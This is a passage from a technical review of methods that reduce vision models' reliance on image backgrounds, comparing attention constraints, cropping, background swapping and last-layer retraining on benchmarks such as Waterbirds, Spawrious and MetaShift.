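Better localisation also led to better classification. When the largest DINOv2 model described a single crop of each Waterbirds image, worst-group accuracy was 94.4% if the smallest model chose the crop and 89.9% if the largest did. A central crop of the same size gave 86.3%, and a random crop 47.4%. But a larger central crop, 128 pixels wide, reached 94.9% without using attention. Most birds in Waterbirds are near the centre, which explains this result and makes the benchmark a weak test of whether a method can find objects.

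### What the crops gain and lose

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on five benchmarks. Spawrious pairs dog breeds with locations, either one to one or in groups. MetaShift Animals tests each of eight kinds of animal in settings where it didn't appear during training, and its figures are for the worst class. The first two columns of results use the largest DINOv2 model, with 1.1 billion parameters. The last column comes from Rammohan and colleagues' own run of the two-stage network, which uses an 86-million-parameter transformer to describe the object.

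| Benchmark | Whole image | Crops | Two-stage network, four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, one to one | 77.7% | 79.9% | 80.6% |
| Spawrious, groups | 52.4% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| MetaShift cats and dogs | 76.8% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| MetaShift Animals | 75.9% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The crops helped on the first three benchmarks, made almost no difference on cats and dogs, and lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on MetaShift Animals. A new background isn't necessarily associated with the wrong animal, so hiding it may help less, while a small crop can cut off part of a giraffe or remove helpful context. The effect of using more crops also varied by benchmark. When the smallest DINOv2 model did both jobs, going from one 64-pixel crop to four raised worst-class accuracy on MetaShift Animals from 61.8% to 68.3%, but lowered average accuracy on one-to-one Spawrious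 from 91.5% to 86.0%.

Rammohan and colleagues conclude that pre-trained attention generalises better than the two-stage network's learned selection when the test settings differ strongly from training, but the results on MetaShift Animals don't support this once the networks are the same size. Pre-trained attention reached a worst-class accuracy of 68.2% when an 86-million-parameter transformer processed the crops, slightly below the two-stage network's 68.8%. The same transformer did better than both, at 70.3%, when given the whole image. These results are far below the 88.6% that Aniraj and colleagues reported, possibly because the two groups built the task differently. In Rammohan and colleagues' version, every training cat is indoors and every training dog is outdoors, and the test set reverses the pairing.

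Part of the benefit of cropping comes from enlarging the object, as it did with the camera-trap images. With the smallest DINOv2 model, crops raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.7% to 80.4%, but enlarging the whole image to 518 by 518 pixels raised it to 81.6%. Enlargement also did slightly better than cropping on MetaShift Animals. Cropping did clearly better on Spawrious and on cats and dogs, so removing the background probably helped there as well.

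Attention-guided crops fail when the label doesn't concern the most prominent object. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the task was to tell whether a person has blond hair. Blond men are rare in the training data, and a classifier given the whole image recognised only 31.1% of them. With attention-guided crops this fell to 23.3%, because the attention focused on the face or body instead of the hair. Training a small extra network to redirect the attention raised accuracy on this group to 66.1%, but the method then needs task-specific training.

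### Training patches to stay within the object

*Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) keeps every patch in the image and adds a penalty on attention that crosses the object's boundary. This penalty acts directly on the attention weights in chosen layers, unlike a relevance penalty. The network needs object outlines only during training.

Let B be a matrix in which b_ij = 1 if patches i and j touch the same object region, and 0 otherwise. The method turns each row of B into a target with softmax and compares it with the network's attention weights. With the rows of background patches set to zero in both matrices, the loss is

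$$L_{OFA} = \lVert S'' - B''\rVert_2, \qquad L = L_{task} + 0.7\,L_{OFA}$$

where S″ holds the network's attention and B″ the target. In an image of a dog and a cat, the loss encourages the dog's patches to attend to the dog and not to the cat or the room. Two dogs count as a single region, because the outlines mark classes and not individual animals.

Trivedy and colleagues' formula doesn't quite match their stated aim, which is for each object patch to divide its attention equally among the object's k patches and give none to the rest. With k = 40, each object patch should receive 1/40, or 0.025. But the formula uses softmax, which gives zeros a positive weight. Applied to 40 ones and 156 zeros, it gives each object patch about 0.010 and each background patch about 0.004, which leaves 59% of the target on the background. Dividing the row by its sum would give the intended values. If the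 software implements the formula literally, the penalty is much weaker than described.

Each object patch has the same total attention in its target row, so a patch from a small object counts as much as one from a large object. The large object still affects the loss more overall because it has more patches. The loss also does not constrain background patches, which can still collect information about the object.

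Trivedy and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 COCO photographs with changed backgrounds. They kept the objects in place and used an image generator to replace the rest with an ocean, desert, forest, meadow or beach. The networks had to name every kind of object in the picture. The table shows how far mean average precision fell on the new backgrounds. Mean average precision is high when a network ranks images that contain a class above images that don't.

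| Vision transformer | Ordinary training | With the attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base, pre-trained on standard ImageNet | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Base, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 9.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Large, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 6.9 points | 3.0 points |

This is good evidence that the loss reduced the networks' dependence on the background, even if the loss doesn't work exactly as described. Both versions of each network were given the same generated images, so flaws in the images can't explain the difference unless the new loss also made the networks less sensitive to such flaws. The training set had outlines for more than 118,000 photographs, compared with 1,500 images in the trials of relevance penalties.

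### Subtracting the attention given to poor matches

Inhibited self-attention, which van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) describe in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, needs no outlines. Each layer computes a second set of weights, A⁻, by applying softmax to the scores with their signs reversed, so that the poorest matches get the largest weights. It subtracts these from the ordinary weights, A⁺:

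$$\tilde A_{ij} = \max\left(A^{+}_{ij} - \alpha A^{-}_{ij},\; 10^{-10}\right)$$

and then divides each row by its total. The number α sets the strength of the subtraction. It starts at 1 and changes during training. The final weights are always positive, but those of poor matches can be almost zero.

In the example with 40 object patches whose scores are higher by 1, A⁺ is about 0.0103 for an object patch and 0.0038 for a background patch, while A⁻ is 0.0022 for an object patch and 0.0059 for a background patch. With α = 1, subtracting A⁻ from A⁺ gives 0.0081 for an object patch and a negative value for a background patch, so the background's share of attention falls from 59% to practically nothing.

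The same arithmetic would remove the object if the background had higher scores. For any positive α, a patch never ends up with less weight than a lower-scoring patch in the same row. The subtraction therefore exaggerates whatever bias the network has learned, and any shift towards objects must come from training. The main version of the network also classifies the average of all final patch tokens, so background tokens still contribute directly to the prediction.

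The effect on relevance maps was much larger than on accuracy. When van der Wal and colleagues kept only the strongest parts of each map, the share of relevance on the object was more than 25 points higher than in an ordinary transformer. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group, waterbirds on land, rose from 81.6% to 83.8%, and in a second transformer, DeiT, from 81.5% to 83.5%, averaged over three runs. For landbirds on water, the other rare combination, accuracy rose by 1.8 points in the first transformer but fell by 0.6 in DeiT.

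Van der Wal and colleagues also pasted COCO objects onto volcanoes, canyons, glaciers, snowy mountains and desert sand. The average precision of an object detector built on the ordinary transformer fell from 38.2% to 37.5%, while the version with inhibition stayed at 38.6%. They call the drop substantial, but it was only 0.7 points, which left little for any method to improve.

### Changing how the network summarises the image

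SVD-ViT and LaSt-ViT change the summary that the classifier receives. Their evaluations measured ordinary accuracy or localisation and didn't place objects on new backgrounds, so they can't show whether either method reduces dependence on the background.

Murata and Hotta built SVD-ViT on the idea that the strongest patterns in a network's tokens often follow the object. Singular value decomposition finds such patterns. If X is the matrix of tokens, one row per token, then

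$$X \approx U_n \Sigma_n V_n^{\top}, \qquad S = U_n^{\top} X$$

Each column of U_n assigns a weight to every token, and the corresponding row of S is the resulting weighted sum. The network normalises these n = 8 rows and uses them as new tokens in place of the class token. The patch tokens remain, so later layers can still use the background.

The strongest pattern may not be the object. Darcet and colleagues found that 2% of the tokens in a large model had vectors ten times as long as the rest. In an image with 196 tokens, that would be about four tokens, and their combined squared length would be about twice that of the other 192. They could therefore dominate the decomposition. Murata and Hotta found spikes of this kind in deeper layers and added optional modules that learn which patterns to use. The modules helped on some datasets but not on others.

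SVD-ViT improved accuracy on all five datasets, with the largest gains on aircraft models (from 77.9% to 80.7%) and on CUB's bird species (from 84.5% to 87.0%). These are the best results from 12 combinations of layer and modules, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat. Eight ordinary class tokens gave only 84.6% on the birds, which suggests that the improvement is not due only to having more tokens. Waterbird200, which uses the same bird photographs with different backgrounds, would be a natural next test.

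LaSt-ViT, the remedy that Shi and colleagues propose for information about the object spreading into background tokens, averages only selected patch tokens. The method treats the numbers in each token as a signal and smooths it by damping its high frequencies. It then gives entry j of token i a stability score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat x_{ij}}{\lvert \hat x_{ij} - x_{ij}\rvert + \varepsilon}$$

Here x is the original value, x̂ is the smoothed value, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score is about 20 if smoothing changes an entry from 2.1 to 2.0, and 4 if it changes the entry from 2.5 to 2.0. Entry j of the image summary is the average of that entry over the K tokens where it scores highest, so different entries can come from different patches.

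Shi and colleagues expect object patches to be more stable under smoothing because their content is more uniform. This isn't obvious, since smoothing depends on which entries in a token are neighbours, and the order of those entries is largely arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. The network may learn a useful order when it trains with this rule.

LaSt-ViT greatly improved localisation but changed accuracy much less. Point-in-Box rose from 42.7% to 55.1% for a label-trained transformer and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO. A text-trained transformer scored 55.3% on ImageNet when it averaged all 196 patches and 56.2% when it selected 98 per entry. Without further training, its score for outlining objects in VOC photographs rose from 13.5 to 75.9. In a label-trained network with 49 patches, selection slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy, from 64.9% with all patches to 64.8% with K = 7.

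LaSt-ViT makes its selection after the last layer, when the tokens have already exchanged information. A token from the bird's wing may therefore contain information about the water, as it can under a late mask. LaSt-ViT also changes how the network learns, so it may leak less background information than the late masks in the Waterbird200 comparison, but a higher Point-in-Box score isn't enough to show that it does.

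### Recognising the object before adding the context

Masking discards context that may be needed to identify an object or to account for lighting when judging its colour. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas address this by recognising the object first and then combining the result with its context. This keeps the surroundings available for cases such as the tightly cropped car that CLIP classified as a plug.

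Combining the two doesn't remove the trade-off in the Waterbirds example. When a waterbird is hard to make out, using the background helps if the bird is on water but can still produce the wrong label if it is on land.

Separating the object from its context still has two advantages over training one network on whole photographs. The object classifier has to learn to recognise birds without using the water, so an easy background can't slow that learning. The weight given to the context can also be adjusted separately, which makes it easier to correct for a new place. Both advantages depend on finding the object first, because if the crop misses the bird, the label will be based on the context.

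## Trials of changed training data and retrained final layers

Relevance penalties and masks are meant to limit how much a network relies on background patches. Researchers can instead change the training images so that the background no longer predicts the label, or keep the trained network and replace only its final classifier. Attention-based remedies should be compared with these methods, some of which require much less computation.

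### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train classifiers on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other training images. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. A small convolutional network, the detector, labels each square of a 16-by-16 grid as foreground or background. To train it for Waterbirds, one person marked the birds in 287 images, which took a little over four hours.
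2. An inpainting network fills the hole where the object was, which gives a complete background.
3. During training, the method picks a class at random, picks a background from that class, and pastes a randomly resized, shifted and rotated object onto it.

The detector uses two cut-offs. A square must score high to count as part of the object, so that little scenery is pasted along with it. A much lower score is enough to remove a square from the background, because the inpainting network might otherwise turn a leftover wing into a new bird.

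The choice of background doesn't depend on the bird, so the background no longer predicts the label. Nobody has to label the backgrounds, and the finished classifier runs without the detector or the inpainting network.

Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds, once with all four groups and once without the mismatched images (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land). The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss.

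| Method | ResNet-50, all groups | ResNet-50, no mismatched images | Transformer, all groups | Transformer, no mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| Final layer retrained on balanced data | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| Chang and colleagues (2021) | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

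The paper reports a 44.3-point lead for the transformer, which compares AutoBackSwap (89.8% in the last column) with an older augmentation method (45.5%) rather than with ordinary training. The older method also changes objects and backgrounds, but adds two loss terms. One rewards the correct label when only the object remains, and the other penalises that label when the object is gone. The older method used exact outlines for every training image, so AutoBackSwap did better with less supervision.

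The size of AutoBackSwap's lead is less reliable. It was 13.1 points with ResNet-50, but switching to the transformer lowered AutoBackSwap's score by only 2.4 points and the older method's by 33.6. The researchers had adapted the ResNet-50 settings with a general recipe instead of tuning them again, which may do more harm to a method that has to balance three loss terms. The older method's results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Removing every mismatched image lowered AutoBackSwap's score by only 1 point with the transformer and 0.8 with ResNet-50, which is a better measure of its value.

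Inpainting quality mattered little, since filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Errors in the detector's training labels mattered more when the labels left out parts of the bird, which lowered accuracy sharply. Including some background in the labels did little harm.

Results on Spawrious were more mixed. In the easiest one-to-one version, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training and 93.3% for the older method. All three benchmarks in the study consist of pasted or computer-generated images, so it is still unknown how much AutoBackSwap would help on unedited photographs.

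### Retraining only the final layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a remedy that needs much less computation. They train a network as usual, freeze it, discard the final layer and fit a new one on a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

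Retraining the final layer works because the frozen network can already recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on the usual composite images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
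| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds did well once the background was removed. The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they didn't have to learn what a bird looks like from Waterbirds.

Suppose the frozen network outputs two numbers, f and b, where f is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and b is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the final layer computes 2f + 3b, a waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier labels it a landbird. Changing the weights to 5 and 0 raises the score to 5, which corrects the error without changing the frozen network.

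The new weights have to be learned from images in which f and b differ. If every image is matched, f = b, and the rules 2f + 3b, 5f and 5b all give the same scores. This explains why final-layer retraining fell to 15.1% and 20.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's trials without mismatched images, even though the bird features were probably present.

Retraining the final layer also fails if the network never learned the object. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle, a new final layer could not identify the vehicle with high accuracy. When the digit matched in 99% or 95% of images, a new final layer came close to the accuracy of a network trained on vehicles alone.

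### Is it the retraining or the balance?

Balancing the groups requires someone to label them. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports large gains using group labels only to choose between models. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, also avoid training on group labels by giving more weight to images that the original network gets wrong. The weight is proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, with an adjustment for class size. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95.

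These results suggested that retraining might help even on data as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the balance of the training and retraining sets separately while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly outperformed ordinary training only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. When the two sets were equally balanced, retraining gave little or no gain.

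Hill and colleagues also explain the earlier success on Waterbirds. The images for retraining came from the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. Weighting by errors has a similar effect, since many of the errors are mismatched images. But it can't create mismatched images where there are none, and without them it reached only 22.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's trials.

### Retraining the pooling step as well

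In many convolutional networks, the last step before the classifier is average pooling. If the object fills 10 positions of a 7-by-7 grid, the other 39 contribute 80% of the average. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, argue that this mixes object and background so thoroughly that a new final layer can't separate them. They replace the equal weights with attention weights that depend on the image:

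$$h_j = \sum_{u} a_{ju}\,x_{ju}$$

Here x_ju is feature j at position u, and a_ju is its weight. Average pooling would set every a_ju to 1/49. The researchers train the new pooling step and final layer together on 1,000 balanced images and freeze the rest of the network.

To measure how much the network depended on each half of a picture, the researchers used pictures with a digit above a photograph of an object, replaced one half at a time, and recorded how much the output changed. The object's half accounted for 69.9% of the total change after ordinary training, 81.6% after final-layer retraining and 95.2% with the new pooling step. The figure was 95.6% for a network trained without the correlation between digit and object.

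A final layer can sometimes recover the foreground from features that mix it with the background. If one feature is f + b and another is f + 2b, where f is the foreground signal and b is the background signal, the layer can compute 2(f + b) − (f + 2b) = f. Mixing alone therefore doesn't explain why the final layer falls short. With hundreds of noisy features and only 1,000 images, finding such combinations may be too hard.

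The gains on photographs were smaller. Accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds images rose from 73.3% with final-layer retraining to 74.6%, still below Group DRO's 76.7%. On SpuCo-Animals, a harder task with four classes, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.1%. Coloured digits showed no clear gain. The misleading colour lies on the digit itself, so choosing positions can't help.

The 73.3% doesn't contradict the 92.9% from Kirichenko and colleagues, because Chew and Wang trained a smaller network from scratch, used more training images, and averaged over all mismatched images instead of reporting the worst group.

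Chew and Wang tested only convolutional networks. In a vision transformer with average pooling, new pooling weights could leak background information in the same way as a late mask.

### Why rare classes may be more exposed

Many real data sets have a few common classes and a long tail of rare ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OFBD* that networks do badly on rare classes partly because they learn the background instead of the object. A small sample can make a background look more informative than it is. If half of all photographs of an animal show snow, the chance that five random photographs all show snow is 1 in 32. With 500 photographs, it is practically zero. A data set with many rare classes will probably contain some such coincidences.

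Chen and colleagues compared a network trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small pictures) with one trained on the full set. The average background features differed between the two networks by 0.79 for common classes and only slightly more, 0.86, for rare ones. The difference between common and rare classes was clearer in a second measure, the background's share of the gradient, which rose during training by 3.6 for rare classes and 0.4 for common ones. Both measures use class activation maps, a type of attribution map, to locate the background, so any errors in those maps affect both results.

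The remedy, OFBD, has two parts. The first keeps a rectangle from one training image and fills the rest with another image. A small selector network learns which rectangle to keep. It receives a reward when the classifier gives the mixed image a higher probability for the class of the kept rectangle than for the class of the surroundings.

The second part lowers the weight of positions whose features are close to the image's average, which it assumes are mostly background. Each position gets a background score B between 0 and 1, and its weight in the final average is 1 − 0.5B. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, B averaged 0.63 on the background and 0.37 on objects. These scores give weights of about 0.68 and 0.82, so a typical background position still counts about 84% as much as an object position.

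On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, OFBD raised an ordinary network's accuracy on rare classes from 9.1% to 23.9% and left accuracy on common classes almost unchanged. Gains were smaller for methods already designed for unequal classes. For a ViT-B on the unbalanced ImageNet, overall accuracy rose from 37.5% to 39.2%. When Chen and colleagues made the imbalance more extreme, OFBD began to reduce accuracy on common classes. At a ratio of 400 to 1, the reduction was 3.7 points, as large as the gain on rare classes.

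Chen and colleagues also changed the backgrounds, using a method called BCL as the baseline:

| Test images | BCL | BCL with OFBD |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 40.2% | 42.0% |
| Background only | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Object on a swapped background | 31.2% | 38.2% |

Compared with showing the object alone, swapping the background lowered accuracy by 9.0 points before OFBD and by 3.8 points after. The network could still use background information almost as well after OFBD. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with pasted images, since OFBD trains the network on them.

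It is less certain that separating object from background causes the gains in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, BCL reached 52.2% accuracy when the rectangle was chosen at random, 52.4% when a dedicated segmentation network chose it, and 54.2% with the learned selector. Chen and colleagues suggest that a rectangle containing the complete object leaves too little room for a new background.

### What each remedy needs

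The table compares what these methods require in training with the needs of relevance penalties and hard masks.

| Remedy | Object outlines | Group labels | Mismatched images | Parts to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBackSwap | Coarse, for a few hundred images | No | No | Detector and whole classifier |
| Final layer, balanced data | No | Yes, to balance the set | Yes | Final layer |
| Final layer, weighted by errors | No | No | Yes | Final layer |
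| Deep Attention Reweighting | No | Yes, to balance the set | Yes | Pooling step and final layer |
| OFBD | No | No | No | Selector and whole classifier |
| Relevance penalty | For about 1,500 images, by hand or automatic | No | No | An already trained network, by fine-tuning |
| Hard mask, two-stage network | No | No | No | Both stages |

Methods that train without group labels may still use them to choose settings. Roder and Schweighofer tuned AutoBackSwap on the version of Waterbirds with mismatched images, partly by worst-group accuracy, and kept those settings for the version without such images.

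Few of the published scores can be ranked fairly. AutoBackSwap scored 93.0% with ResNet-50 and all four groups. That is 2.3 points above Roder and Schweighofer's own run of final-layer retraining, but practically equal to the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for the same method. The two methods also use different supervision. The two-stage mask scored higher on the same benchmark, but it was built on DINOv2, which did nearly as well without a mask. Most of the mask's lead over the ResNet-50 results therefore probably comes from the stronger network.
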